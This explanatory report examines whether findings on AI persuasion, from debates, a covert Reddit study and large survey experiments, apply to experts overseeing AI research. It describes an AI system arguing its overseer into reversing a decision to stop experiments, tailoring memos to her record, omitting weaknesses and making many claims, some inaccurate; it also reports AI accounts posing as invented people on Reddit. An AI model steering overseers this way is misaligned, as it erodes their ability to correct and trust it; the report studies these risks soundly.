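# Whether findings on AI persuasion apply to experts who oversee AI research

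## What persuasion experiments measure and what an expert overseer decides

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system to change what a person believes or does. Since 2023, researchers have run many experiments in which large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, try to change people's minds about politics, conspiracy theories or quiz questions, and the models often succeed. Most participants are members of the public who take part online for a small payment. Over the same period, AI systems have started to carry out research, supervised by specialists. It is much less clear whether findings about survey participants also apply to those specialists.

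For example, a specialist in training language models might have an AI system run experiments on a new way of filtering the training text, meant to make models better at mathematics. The early results look good, but she suspects that some of the test questions slipped into the training text and the models are only reproducing answers they have already seen. She stops the experiments. The AI system then sends her a two-page argument for resuming them, with an estimate of how many questions could have leaked, a comparison with published results, and a claim that the improvement remains without the suspect questions. She has to decide whether to resume the experiments.

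An expert overseer is a specialist who approves, redirects or stops research done by an AI system in the specialist's own field. The AI system is the persuader, the party that argues. The overseer is the target, the person whose view the persuader is trying to change.

The researcher is invented, but AI companies already describe something close to her situation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports on a benchmark in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. In its guidance for its Claude models, Anthropic also says that they should not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct them. An open written argument is compatible with such a rule because the researcher keeps the power to stop the work,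 but the argument may change how she uses that power.

### How a persuasion experiment works

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used the standard design with 76,977 British participants and 19 language models. Participants first rated their agreement with a political statement on a percentage scale. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a treatment or control group. The treatment group chatted with a model instructed to argue for a fixed position, for between two and ten exchanges and about nine minutes on average. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone rated the statement again.

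Experiments include a control group because people's ratings change even without an argument. People reconsider, or move the marker a little further the second time. In some experiments the control group also chats with an AI, but about an unrelated subject. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the control conversations covered topics such as recycling and artificial sweeteners. Because assignment is random, the two groups are alike on average, so the experimenters can attribute the remaining difference between them to the argument.

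The persuasive effect is the average change in the targets' agreement with a statement, in percentage points, minus the average change in a control group that nobody argued with. Suppose a hundred people talk to a persuasive AI about the statement "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre", and another hundred have a neutral chat. Both groups start at an average agreement of 40 out of 100. The first group ends at 52 and the control group at 42, so the persuasive effect is 12 minus 2, or ten percentage points.

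An average effect of ten points on a 100-point scale could come from a hundred people each moving ten points, with few of them changing sides, or from ten people moving from 0 to 100 while ninety don't move. The researcher has to decide whether to resume the experiments, not rate her agreement on a scale, so the switch rate is more useful here than the average. The switch rate is the share of targets who end up choosing the answer the persuader argued for. If a hundred people pick answer A on a two-option question, the AI argues for B, and thirty finish on B, the switch rate is 30%.

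This figure needs a baseline too, because unsure people change their answers when asked the same question twice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, estimated the chance of a spontaneous switch as (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence in the original answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula gives 40% at a confidence of 0.2 and 5% at 0.9, so a switch rate of 30% would be strong evidence of persuasion among confident people but no evidence of it among unsure people. The formula is an assumption about how doubt leads to switching. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, instead measured the baseline directly by having a separate group take the same quiz with no persuader. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a stricter count where the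 data allow, including only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Without a restriction like this, people who agreed with the AI all along count as persuaded.

An effect on attitudes may also not predict an effect on behaviour, which is what matters in the researcher's case. In the experiments on political action, which measured petition signing and donations as well as attitudes, the effects on attitudes and on behaviour did not correlate.

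### Two meanings of "expert"

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the best-known study of that year, compared how well AI systems, elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers could persuade ordinary participants recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. The AI systems were more persuasive than the human experts. The experts only did the persuading, so the experiment did not test how well a debater or canvasser would resist the AI's arguments.

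Research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways a weaker judge can supervise a stronger AI system, also uses "expert" for the party that argues. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the AI models are the "experts" and the judges are the non-experts. Most of this work uses one of two test formats. In debate, two AI advocates argue opposite answers before a judge. In consultancy, one advocate argues a single answer, and the experimenters usually make that answer the wrong one half the time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a judge in consultancy. The researcher is in that position too. Her case is open consultancy, in which the AI picks its own side, since nobody told the system to argue for resuming. In *On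 scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), judges did much worse under open consultancy than under debate whenever the AI had picked the wrong side. Those judges were weaker language models, so the result is at most a warning about human judges.

An expert overseer is a target of persuasion who knows the subject, and few studies test such people. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which deals with AI in legal decisions, notes that comparisons with human subjects have mostly relied on paid survey respondents, and argues that senior lawyers and judges would be the proper comparison.

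### Three candidate answers

Specialists may be harder to persuade than the public because of their subject knowledge, meaning what they already know about the matter being argued over. This knowledge can be self-rated, tested or shown by credentials. The researcher, for example, knows how test questions usually leak and how large a gain from filtering would be plausible. Need for cognition, a person's measured inclination to engage in effortful thinking, is a related but separate trait, since someone may enjoy hard thinking and know nothing about model training.

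Experts may instead be swayed as much as anyone else. An AI can put many claims into a short text. Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. If a two-page text contains forty such claims, a researcher may be able to check any one of them but not have time to check them all. Her training might even make her easier to persuade, since she can follow technical arguments that a layperson couldn't.

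Specialists may also overrate their own resistance, which is compatible with either of the other answers. Suppose an argument makes 40% of the public switch, and specialists guess that it would make 5% of them switch. If 20% of them do, they are more resistant than the public but still overconfident. If 40% do, they are as persuadable as the public, and their guess is even further off. Testing for overconfidence requires a forecast or self-report from each person to compare with their behaviour, and an ordinary persuasion experiment with a rating before and after does not collect one.

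People in general may be influenced by an AI adviser without reporting more trust in it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on AI arguments tailored to the individual, found that participants revised judgements they had already reasoned through, with no statistically significant rise in their trust in the system or their confidence in the decision. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that trust and confidence stayed the same, but asking people how they feel about an adviser still looks like a poor way to find out whether it has influenced them.

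### Two errors an overseer can make

The researcher can err by reversing a correct decision to stop or by sticking to a wrong one. If the leaked questions explain the improvement, resuming wastes computing time and may spread a false result. If they don't, refusing to resume loses a real discovery.

Each error has a familiar bias behind it. Automation bias is following a machine's recommendation when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it, and it makes people more likely to give up a right decision. Confirmation bias is favouring information that fits what one already believes, and it makes people more likely to cling to a wrong one. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, worry mainly about the two working together, when an evaluator assumes that the system is competent and interprets everything it produces accordingly. The researcher has already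 decided against the system's recommendation, so for her the two biases push in opposite directions.

General resistance means being hard to persuade with any argument, good or bad, while discrimination means being persuaded more often by correct arguments than by incorrect ones. Experiments on questions with known answers study discrimination by measuring the truth advantage, which is how much more often persuaders succeed when they argue for a correct answer than for a wrong one. The figures below are invented and describe an AI that argues 100 times and is right 90 times.

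| Group | Accepts a right argument | Accepts a wrong argument | Right arguments refused, of 90 | Wrong arguments accepted, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 60% | 50% | 36 | 5 |
| Stubborn specialists | 30% | 20% | 63 | 2 |
| Discerning specialists | 60% | 20% | 36 | 2 |

The stubborn specialists are much harder to persuade than the public but no better at telling right arguments from wrong ones. Both groups' acceptance rates are ten points higher for right arguments than for wrong ones. The specialists accept fewer bad arguments but also refuse 27 more good ones. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right and how much harm each error does. In some fields, a single wrong decision to resume could outweigh many lost discoveries. A study that reported only the average switch rate would rank the stubborn group as the safest.

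Researchers on AI advice have made the same distinction in different terms. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Accepting wrong advice is then over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), which tests a training exercise against AI persuasion, concludes that future training should foster discernment as well as resistance.

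Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, show that people can follow advice more often without getting better at telling whether it is correct. They had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. Participants who could see both assessments followed the advice more often when the two agreed, whether or not it was correct. The experimenters had set the AI to be right 75% of the time regardless of agreement, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct. Pricing used cars is very different from overseeing research, but an overseer could make the same mistake by treating the number of lines of support in a memo as proof.

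Zhang and his co-authors model a reviewer who tests an AI's claim piece by piece, accepts it after enough passed checks and rejects it at the first failure. Requiring more checks makes the reviewer less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one by mistake. If the reviewer carries out each check correctly 95% of the time and the AI always answers adequately, a true claim passes five checks about 77% of the time and ten checks about 60%. This result is theoretical and involves no human reviewers, and a real researcher could repeat a failed check before rejecting the claim.

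### How the researcher's case differs from the experiments

The experiments and the researcher's decision differ in at least four respects.

- The topic. The large studies use political statements, and others use trivia, logic puzzles or conspiracy theories. She is judging a technical claim about a set of experiments.
- Prior knowledge. Most participants have no special training in the matter, and some begin with hardly a view on it: in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) the judges started each debate with no strong opinion. She has years of training and has already made a decision.
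- A right answer. A political statement has none that an experimenter can mark, and a quiz question has one that the experimenter knows in advance. Whether leaked questions explain her results is a matter of fact that nobody may have established yet, and whether to resume also depends on cost and on what else the computers could be doing.
- Means of checking. Liu and colleagues barred quiz takers from using web search and AI tools, and Jones and colleagues limited each conversation to five minutes. She can read the code, inspect the logs, ask a colleague or rerun part of the work, if she takes the time.

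## Experiments with the public: debates, personal data and an online forum

Experiments with the public are the source of two widely repeated claims about AI persuasion. The first is that AI persuades people at least as well as other people do, and the second is that it persuades people better when it has information about them. The second claim now looks weaker than it did in 2025.

### Ten-minute debates against GPT-4

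Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people in the United States debate either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. They recruited participants through Prolific between December 2023 and April 2024. Each participant first rated their agreement with a proposition, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, on a scale from 1 to 5. A computer then randomly assigned them a side to defend. They had four minutes to write an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion, and then rated their agreement again.

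The experiment varied three things in a 2 × 2 × 3 design. The opponent was a human or GPT-4. The opponent either did or did not see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The proposition came from one of three groups of ten, sorted by how strong people's opinions on them tend to be. Each of the twelve combinations had 50 debates. When GPT-4 received the personal data, it was told to use them to make its arguments more convincing.

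Salvi and colleagues flipped the ratings where necessary so that a higher number always meant more agreement with the opponent. If a participant had to defend school uniforms, a rating of A became 6 − A, so a drop from 4 to 3 counted as a move of one point towards the opponent. They then compared the odds of ending with a higher rating, meaning the chance of doing so divided by the chance of not doing so.

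| Comparison | Change in odds of higher agreement with the opponent | 95% confidence interval | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data, against human without | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 without personal data, against human without | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 with personal data, against human without | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 |
| GPT-4 with personal data, against GPT-4 without | +48.7% | −2.9% to +127.6% | 0.07 |

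The confidence interval is roughly the range of values that fit the data, and researchers conventionally call a difference significant when the P value is below 0.05. Only GPT-4 with personal data was significantly more persuasive than a human opponent. The experiment's best-known result, that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive in 64.4% of the debates where the two sides differed, is the same finding expressed as a percentage, since odds 1.812 times as high correspond to 1.812 / (1 + 1.812). Without personal data, the equivalent figure is about 55%, and the interval is wide enough that GPT-4 could have been somewhat worse than a human or much better.

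The last row of the table corrects the original article, which reported a P value of 0.04 and concluded that GPT-4 was more persuasive with personal data than without. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) traced that P value to a calculation error. They now say that the comparison cannot establish an advantage from personalisation, probably because each condition had too few debates.

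The experiment also had no control group that skipped the debate, so it measures only differences between kinds of opponent, not a persuasive effect as defined earlier. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants tended to finish more convinced of the side they had been told to defend. On a simpler analysis, GPT-4 with personal data moved people 0.36 points further on the five-point scale than human opponents did, and part of that gap comes from people becoming more convinced of their assigned side when they debated humans. The researcher, who has had to give reasons for stopping the experiments, might become more convinced of her position in the same way, although, unlike the participants, she chose her side.

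GPT-4 with personal data had a significant advantage on propositions where opinions are weak or moderate, but not on those where opinions are strong (+64.2%, with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1%). I think this is weak evidence that strong opinions protect people from persuasion, since the estimate is close to the overall +81.2% and each group of propositions contains only a third of the debates.

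Firmness of opinion is also a poor measure of subject knowledge. A person can be adamant about school uniforms without knowing any research on them. The researchers sorted the propositions by the average opinions of 60 other people. They chose propositions that were easy to understand and debate, and none has a right answer against which an experimenter could mark responses.

About three in four of the people who debated GPT-4 realised they were facing an AI. Participants who believed this, rightly or wrongly, moved further towards their opponent than those who believed they were facing a human (+37.4% in the odds). The direction of cause is unclear, since people may find it easier to concede to a machine, or they may assume that a well-written argument came from one. Either way, suspecting that an AI was arguing did not make these participants noticeably more guarded, which is relevant to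 overseers because they always know that the system is an AI.

### Secret replies on r/changemyview

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who, unlike paid participants in a timed debate, did not know they were being studied. They posted AI-written replies on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply leads the original poster to reconsider or modify the opinion, the poster awards it a "delta" (Δ).

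*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's short write-up, describes how they produced the replies. They removed posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. In the third condition, a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained further on past comments that had earned deltas wrote the replies. For every post, the system generated 16 candidate replies, and another model chose one through a knockout tournament. A member of the team checked the winning reply for harmful content, and a semi-automated account posted it.

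Personalised replies earned a delta 18.0% of the time, generic replies 16.8%, replies in the forum's own style 9.0% and comments by ordinary users 2.7%. The personalised replies also did better than 98% of users who had already earned at least 30 deltas. The write-up calls these users "experts", but their expertise was in persuading others on the forum.

A delta is a looser measure than a switch rate, because a poster can award one and still hold the original opinion. In one example from the write-up, a poster who believed that teachers in high-demand subjects should earn more awarded a delta for a reply that raised factors they had ignored. The posters had also volunteered to hear counterarguments, which makes them unusually open. They had thought about their opinions enough to write them up, but the team did not measure how much they knew about the subjects, and many of the topics were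 matters of value with no correct answer.

The comparison with human users is weaker than the comparison between the three AI conditions. The experiment randomly assigned each post to an AI condition, but human users chose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in. The human results also include hasty comments, while every AI reply was selected as the best of sixteen candidates before it was posted. The team checked that the AI's reply speed could not explain its advantage.

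Missing data are another problem. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the analysis covers only 478 because the team dropped posts that were later deleted. If people who changed their minds deleted their posts more often or less often than others, the rates are off by an unknown amount. The Decoder reported 1,783 comments and 137 deltas for the whole experiment, or roughly 8 deltas per 100 comments. That is well below the write-up's rates for two of the three conditions, presumably because the two sources count different sets of comments.

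The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement, among others. The users had not consented, and the forum's rules forbid AI-generated comments. The researchers admitted breaking the rules but argued that the subject's importance justified it. According to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, a commentary from the University of Melbourne, the ethics board had approved arguments based on values, but the study quickly went further. The University of Zurich gave the lead researcher a formal warning, though at first it defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. Reddit announced formal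 legal demands, and the university told 404 Media that the team had decided not to publish. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers also apologised.

The false identities are an ethical problem, and they also weaken the evidence. A reply from a supposed rape victim persuades partly because of the claimed experience, so the results combine the effect of the arguments with the effect of invented testimony. An AI system that openly reports to an overseer couldn't use that tactic, at least not in this form.

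No journal has reviewed the study, and the team withdrew public access to the write-up, though Retraction Watch had downloaded a copy. That copy is enough to show that AI-written replies can earn deltas from people who don't know they are in an experiment, which makes it less likely that the laboratory results come purely from paid participants trying to be helpful. But an eight-page document with no published data is far too little support for the claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive as humans, and that figure should not be used as an estimate for any other group.

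OpenAI also used the forum in early 2025 to test how persuasive its models were, but posted nothing to it. According to Retraction Watch, which cites a TechCrunch report and the forum's moderators, the test relied on a downloaded copy of the forum. Working from a copy avoids deceiving users but loses the forum's main advantage as a testing ground, because the original posters never see the new replies and can't award them deltas. Somebody else has to judge how convincing the replies are. Such a test can compare the models' persuasive writing with old human comments, but it can't show that anyone changed their mind.

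### Pooling the comparisons with human persuaders

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined studies that compared language models directly with human persuaders. The search ran to 22 May 2025 and found 112 separate records. Seven studies met the criteria, with twelve comparisons and 17,422 participants in total.

They expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ. The pooled value was 0.02 in favour of the AI, with a confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, the AI's advantage would be half a point, and the interval would run from about one point in favour of humans to about two in favour of the AI.

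On average, the AI did about as well as the human persuaders in these studies. This doesn't mean that AI fails to persuade, because the studies didn't compare it with a group that heard no argument. The results also varied a lot, and Hölbling and colleagues put the heterogeneity, I², at 76%, which means that about three quarters of the variation between the twelve results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance.

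Those differences are much harder to identify. Hölbling and colleagues tested the AI model, the subject area and the format (one message or a conversation) separately, and none of them made a significant difference. Combined in one statistical model, the three explained 82% of the variation between studies, and single messages were clearly less persuasive than conversations. But that statistical model estimates six numbers from twelve results, and it ranks the GPT-3 family above the newer GPT-4 family. The researchers warn that it may fit noise.

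All seven studies recruited participants from online panels, and most covered politics or health. Only one of the twelve comparisons, from a quiz experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used questions with answers marked right or wrong. Two others measured how effective readers thought a message was, not whether it changed their minds. The pooled average is therefore a poor guide to how a specialist would respond to a technical argument.

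It is also out of date, since the newest model in the pool is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven later models on 19,145 people in two surveys. In the first, a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for immigrants without legal status by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign advertisement. An earlier experiment in a similar setting had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. But the advertisement was a video of 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbot wrote about 600 words and could answer objections, so the format may explain as much of the gap as the quality of the arguments does. The 2026 comparison with elite debaters and canvassers, in which the AI was also more persuasive,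 is better evidence on that point.

### Does it help to know the target?

Only one study in the meta-analysis, by Salvi and colleagues, gave the AI personal data, so the pooled figures provide almost no evidence about personalisation. Experiments designed to isolate personalisation have mostly found that it has little effect.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two US surveys from May 2024, one of 1,862 people on immigration and one of 1,819 people on the place of teachers' personal and political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's position using a single generic message, a single message tailored to what the participant had said at the start of the survey, a six-turn conversation making direct arguments, or a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the persuader draws reasons for change out of the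 other person. All four approaches moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups, and neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message.

Argyle and colleagues say that their design could detect differences of two points or more. That rules out a large gain from tailoring, but the message's effect was only three points, so the experiment could easily have missed tailoring that made it a third more persuasive. Both topics were divisive national issues on which most participants would already have had a view, and neither had a right answer.

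An earlier experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), which Argyle and colleagues cite, also found little gain from tailoring political messages with a language model. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, had GPT-4 write as a Democrat or a Republican and showed the messages to 4,955 Americans. Overall, messages that matched the reader's party had no significant advantage over messages that didn't. The matched messages did better by 1.7 percentage points when they argued for a position and by 0.6 points when they argued against one, but chance could explain both differences.

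There were two exceptions. Tailoring messages to the reader's party increased their effect by 4.3 points when they claimed that US elections are rigged and by 3.7 points when they opposed vaccine mandates. Whether elections are rigged is a question of fact, although the experiment only recorded whether people agreed. If tailoring helps most on certain claims, and some of them are false, an average over many topics will understate the danger there.

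*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz et al., 2024) provides the strongest evidence for personalisation. It found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to a person's psychological profile influenced attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health. The profiles covered traits such as personality and moral values, which may be more useful to a persuader than age or party affiliation. However, the models were older, and people's stated intentions to buy or do something are a weaker test than their behaviour.

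Another possibility is that personalisation needs a conversation to work. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* raises this as a question for future research, since a model that can see how someone responds has more chances to use what it knows. The debates by Salvi and colleagues were conversations, but their corrected estimate of +48.7% is consistent with either a large gain or none. Hackenburg and colleagues also used conversations in their much larger British experiment, and they attributed more of the models' persuasive power to how developers train and prompt them than to personalisation. The most effective methods worked by getting the models to give more information, which doesn't require knowing anything about the listener.

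The Zurich team reported success rates of 18.0% for personalised replies and 16.8% for generic ones, a difference well within the margin of error. Together, the experiments suggest that demographic data make a message only slightly more persuasive, perhaps by a point or two on average, and that larger gains are possible on some topics.

### What an AI could know about an overseer

Demographic data such as age and party would barely help an AI system convince the researcher who stopped the filtering experiments that leaked test questions don't explain the improvement. A system that works with her could learn much more from her papers, her comments on earlier reports and the record of every experiment she has approved or stopped. It could work out that she distrusts small test sets, that she has twice reversed a decision after seeing a rerun on fresh questions, and that she rarely asks how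 the comparison model was tuned.

Some tailoring of this kind would help the overseer. If the memo begins with the rerun she would have asked for anyway, she saves a day. But if the improvement depends on a badly tuned comparison model and the memo omits this because she is unlikely to ask, it can lead her to the wrong decision even if every sentence in it is true. An experiment on overseers would therefore have to measure whether tailoring raises the switch rate for correct arguments, incorrect ones or both. The experiments on personal data above could not measure this because they did not score whether the persuader was right.

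The Zurich experiment came closest to using a record like hers, because its profiling model read up to 100 of each person's past posts and comments. But that model passed only five demographic guesses to the models writing the replies, so anything the posts revealed about how a person reasons, or which arguments had persuaded them before, did not affect the result.

Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in writing style between GPT-4 with and without personal data. They guess that the data instead affected which issues it raised, and they expect psychological information to have a stronger effect than demographics. Their experiment doesn't directly support either idea, and after the correction it isn't certain that personal data had any effect. But a record of an overseer's past decisions would help a model choose which issues to raise with her, so their guess fits her case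 better than the demographics do.

The researcher, however, may deal with the same AI system for months and can learn from the cases where its memos turned out to be wrong. Participants in the debate and survey experiments encountered the AI once, for a few minutes, and had no such history to draw on.

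## Why AI persuades: the number of claims it can make

An AI becomes a good deal more persuasive when it gives the listener more information, while knowing more about the listener adds little. The best-supported explanation is that a model writes far more text per reply than a person can, and the longer text contains more checkable claims. Readers come away feeling that the arguments were strong and that they learned something, and their views change more. This matters for the researcher who stopped the filtering experiments, because even a specialist can check only a limited number of claims.

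### What raised persuasiveness across 707 issues

In their 2025 experiments in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. One set was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's views at length before arguing (deep canvassing). The "information" instructions, to present plenty of facts and evidence, worked best, with a persuasive effect of 10.6 percentage points compared with 8.3 for the bare instruction to persuade. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the bare instruction.

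GPT-4o counted 466,769 fact-checkable claims in the conversations. To test its counts, Hackenburg and colleagues had two professional fact-checkers go through 198 of the messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87. The instructions that produced more claims were also more persuasive, and each extra claim added about 0.30 points to the persuasive effect on average. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information instructions and fewer than ten under the others. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions, and 75% among the models that companies such as OpenAI had trained themselves.

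Because the instructions were assigned at random, they caused the difference in persuasion, but not necessarily by increasing the number of claims. A model told to use evidence may also write more to the point. Another result from the same study suggests that the number of claims is only part of the explanation. For some models, the team generated at least twelve candidate replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on past conversations, picked the one it predicted would persuade best. With the open-source models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims explain about a seventh of the gain.

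Training and instructions affected a model's persuasiveness more than its size did. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model trained with ten times as much computation would be 1.6 points more persuasive, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points.

The more persuasive models were also less accurate. The fact-checking model rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but for the March 2025 GPT-4o it rated only 62% as accurate under the information instructions and 78% under the others. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. They made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, while the average condition made 5.6, of which 16% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

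The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims. Across the conditions, inaccurate claims added nothing to persuasion beyond increasing the total number of claims. Telling one model to make up information didn't make it significantly more persuasive, but the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of whether lying helps.

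### AI against elite debaters

If persuasion depends on how much information a persuader can deliver, an AI should beat even very skilled people in a typed conversation. The 2026 comparison with human experts tested this in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Hackenburg and colleagues let the debaters choose the ten British policy questions and didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all had the information instructions. The human persuaders came from five groups.

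| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Came top in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Had the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | About 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

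The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The coaching tool let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The leads of 4.6 and 4.1 points come from slightly different comparisons. Against the AI in their own study, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after. Their own improvement was one point, which could be due to chance.

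Participants who initially opposed the position being argued are the closest match to an overseer who has already decided. Among them, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting that position, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders. The AI was more persuasive than the humans in nearly every subgroup, though its lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. Participants could also donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised donations by 21 pence and one with a professional canvasser by about 7 pence.

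### Slowing the AI down

The elite debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds over it, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The team therefore tested a constrained AI that waited about 92 seconds and wrote replies as short as the debaters'. Models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the team reset the target every day:

target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, p is the share of the planned conversations already collected, and M is the AI's average length so far. If E is 51 words and the AI has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of conversations, the new target is (51 − 24) / 0.6, or 45 words.

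The constrained AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6) and 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained AI. The two AIs' conversations lasted about as many turns, but the constrained AI made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unconstrained AI.

Participants also rated their partners, which provides evidence on the third step of the mechanism. When the team constrained the AI, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much participants had learned each fell by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of how well participants felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by 6 to 7 points. So the shorter replies mainly made the AI seem less informative.

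Across 13 human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). Averages hide most of the differences between individual people, so this doesn't mean that the number of claims explains 89% of why one person changes their mind and another doesn't.

The line also uses a logarithmic scale, which implies diminishing returns. After roughly tripling its claims from 12 to 37, the AI would have to triple them again, to about 114, to get the same predicted gain again. It is unclear how many people could read 114 claims in one sitting, let alone weigh them.

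The number of claims alone doesn't explain the debaters' results very well. After coaching, they made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from roughly three claims to between four and five. The constrained AI needed about 12 claims to persuade as well as they did. The debaters may have chosen better claims, or used their few words on the points that mattered to the other person. The limit on the AI also changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fewer claims from that of giving people time to think between replies. Still, when Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between human and AI persuaders was too small to distinguish from zero. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words.

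They offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing, or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. Their data can't distinguish between these.

Newer models may also make more claims per message. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which tested whether telling people about a chatbot's persuasive aim weakens its effect, reused the 2025 persuasion instructions on 60 of the same political positions. It counted 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the original study. The newer model is the most obvious explanation, though the comparison wasn't controlled.

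### People barely noticed the false claims

Two further findings from the 2026 study matter most for oversight. Participants' ratings of whether their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no relationship with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion, and equally associated with participants feeling they had learned a lot. In the terms used for the stubborn and discerning specialists, these participants showed almost no discrimination between individual claims.

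Both findings are correlations, because the team didn't randomly assign people to hear false claims. The participants also had little reason or opportunity to check what they were told. They chatted about public policy for a median of 14 minutes with a stranger who answered each message, and nothing depended on whether they were right. An overseer who knows that the AI may be wrong and is accountable for the decision would presumably check more carefully.

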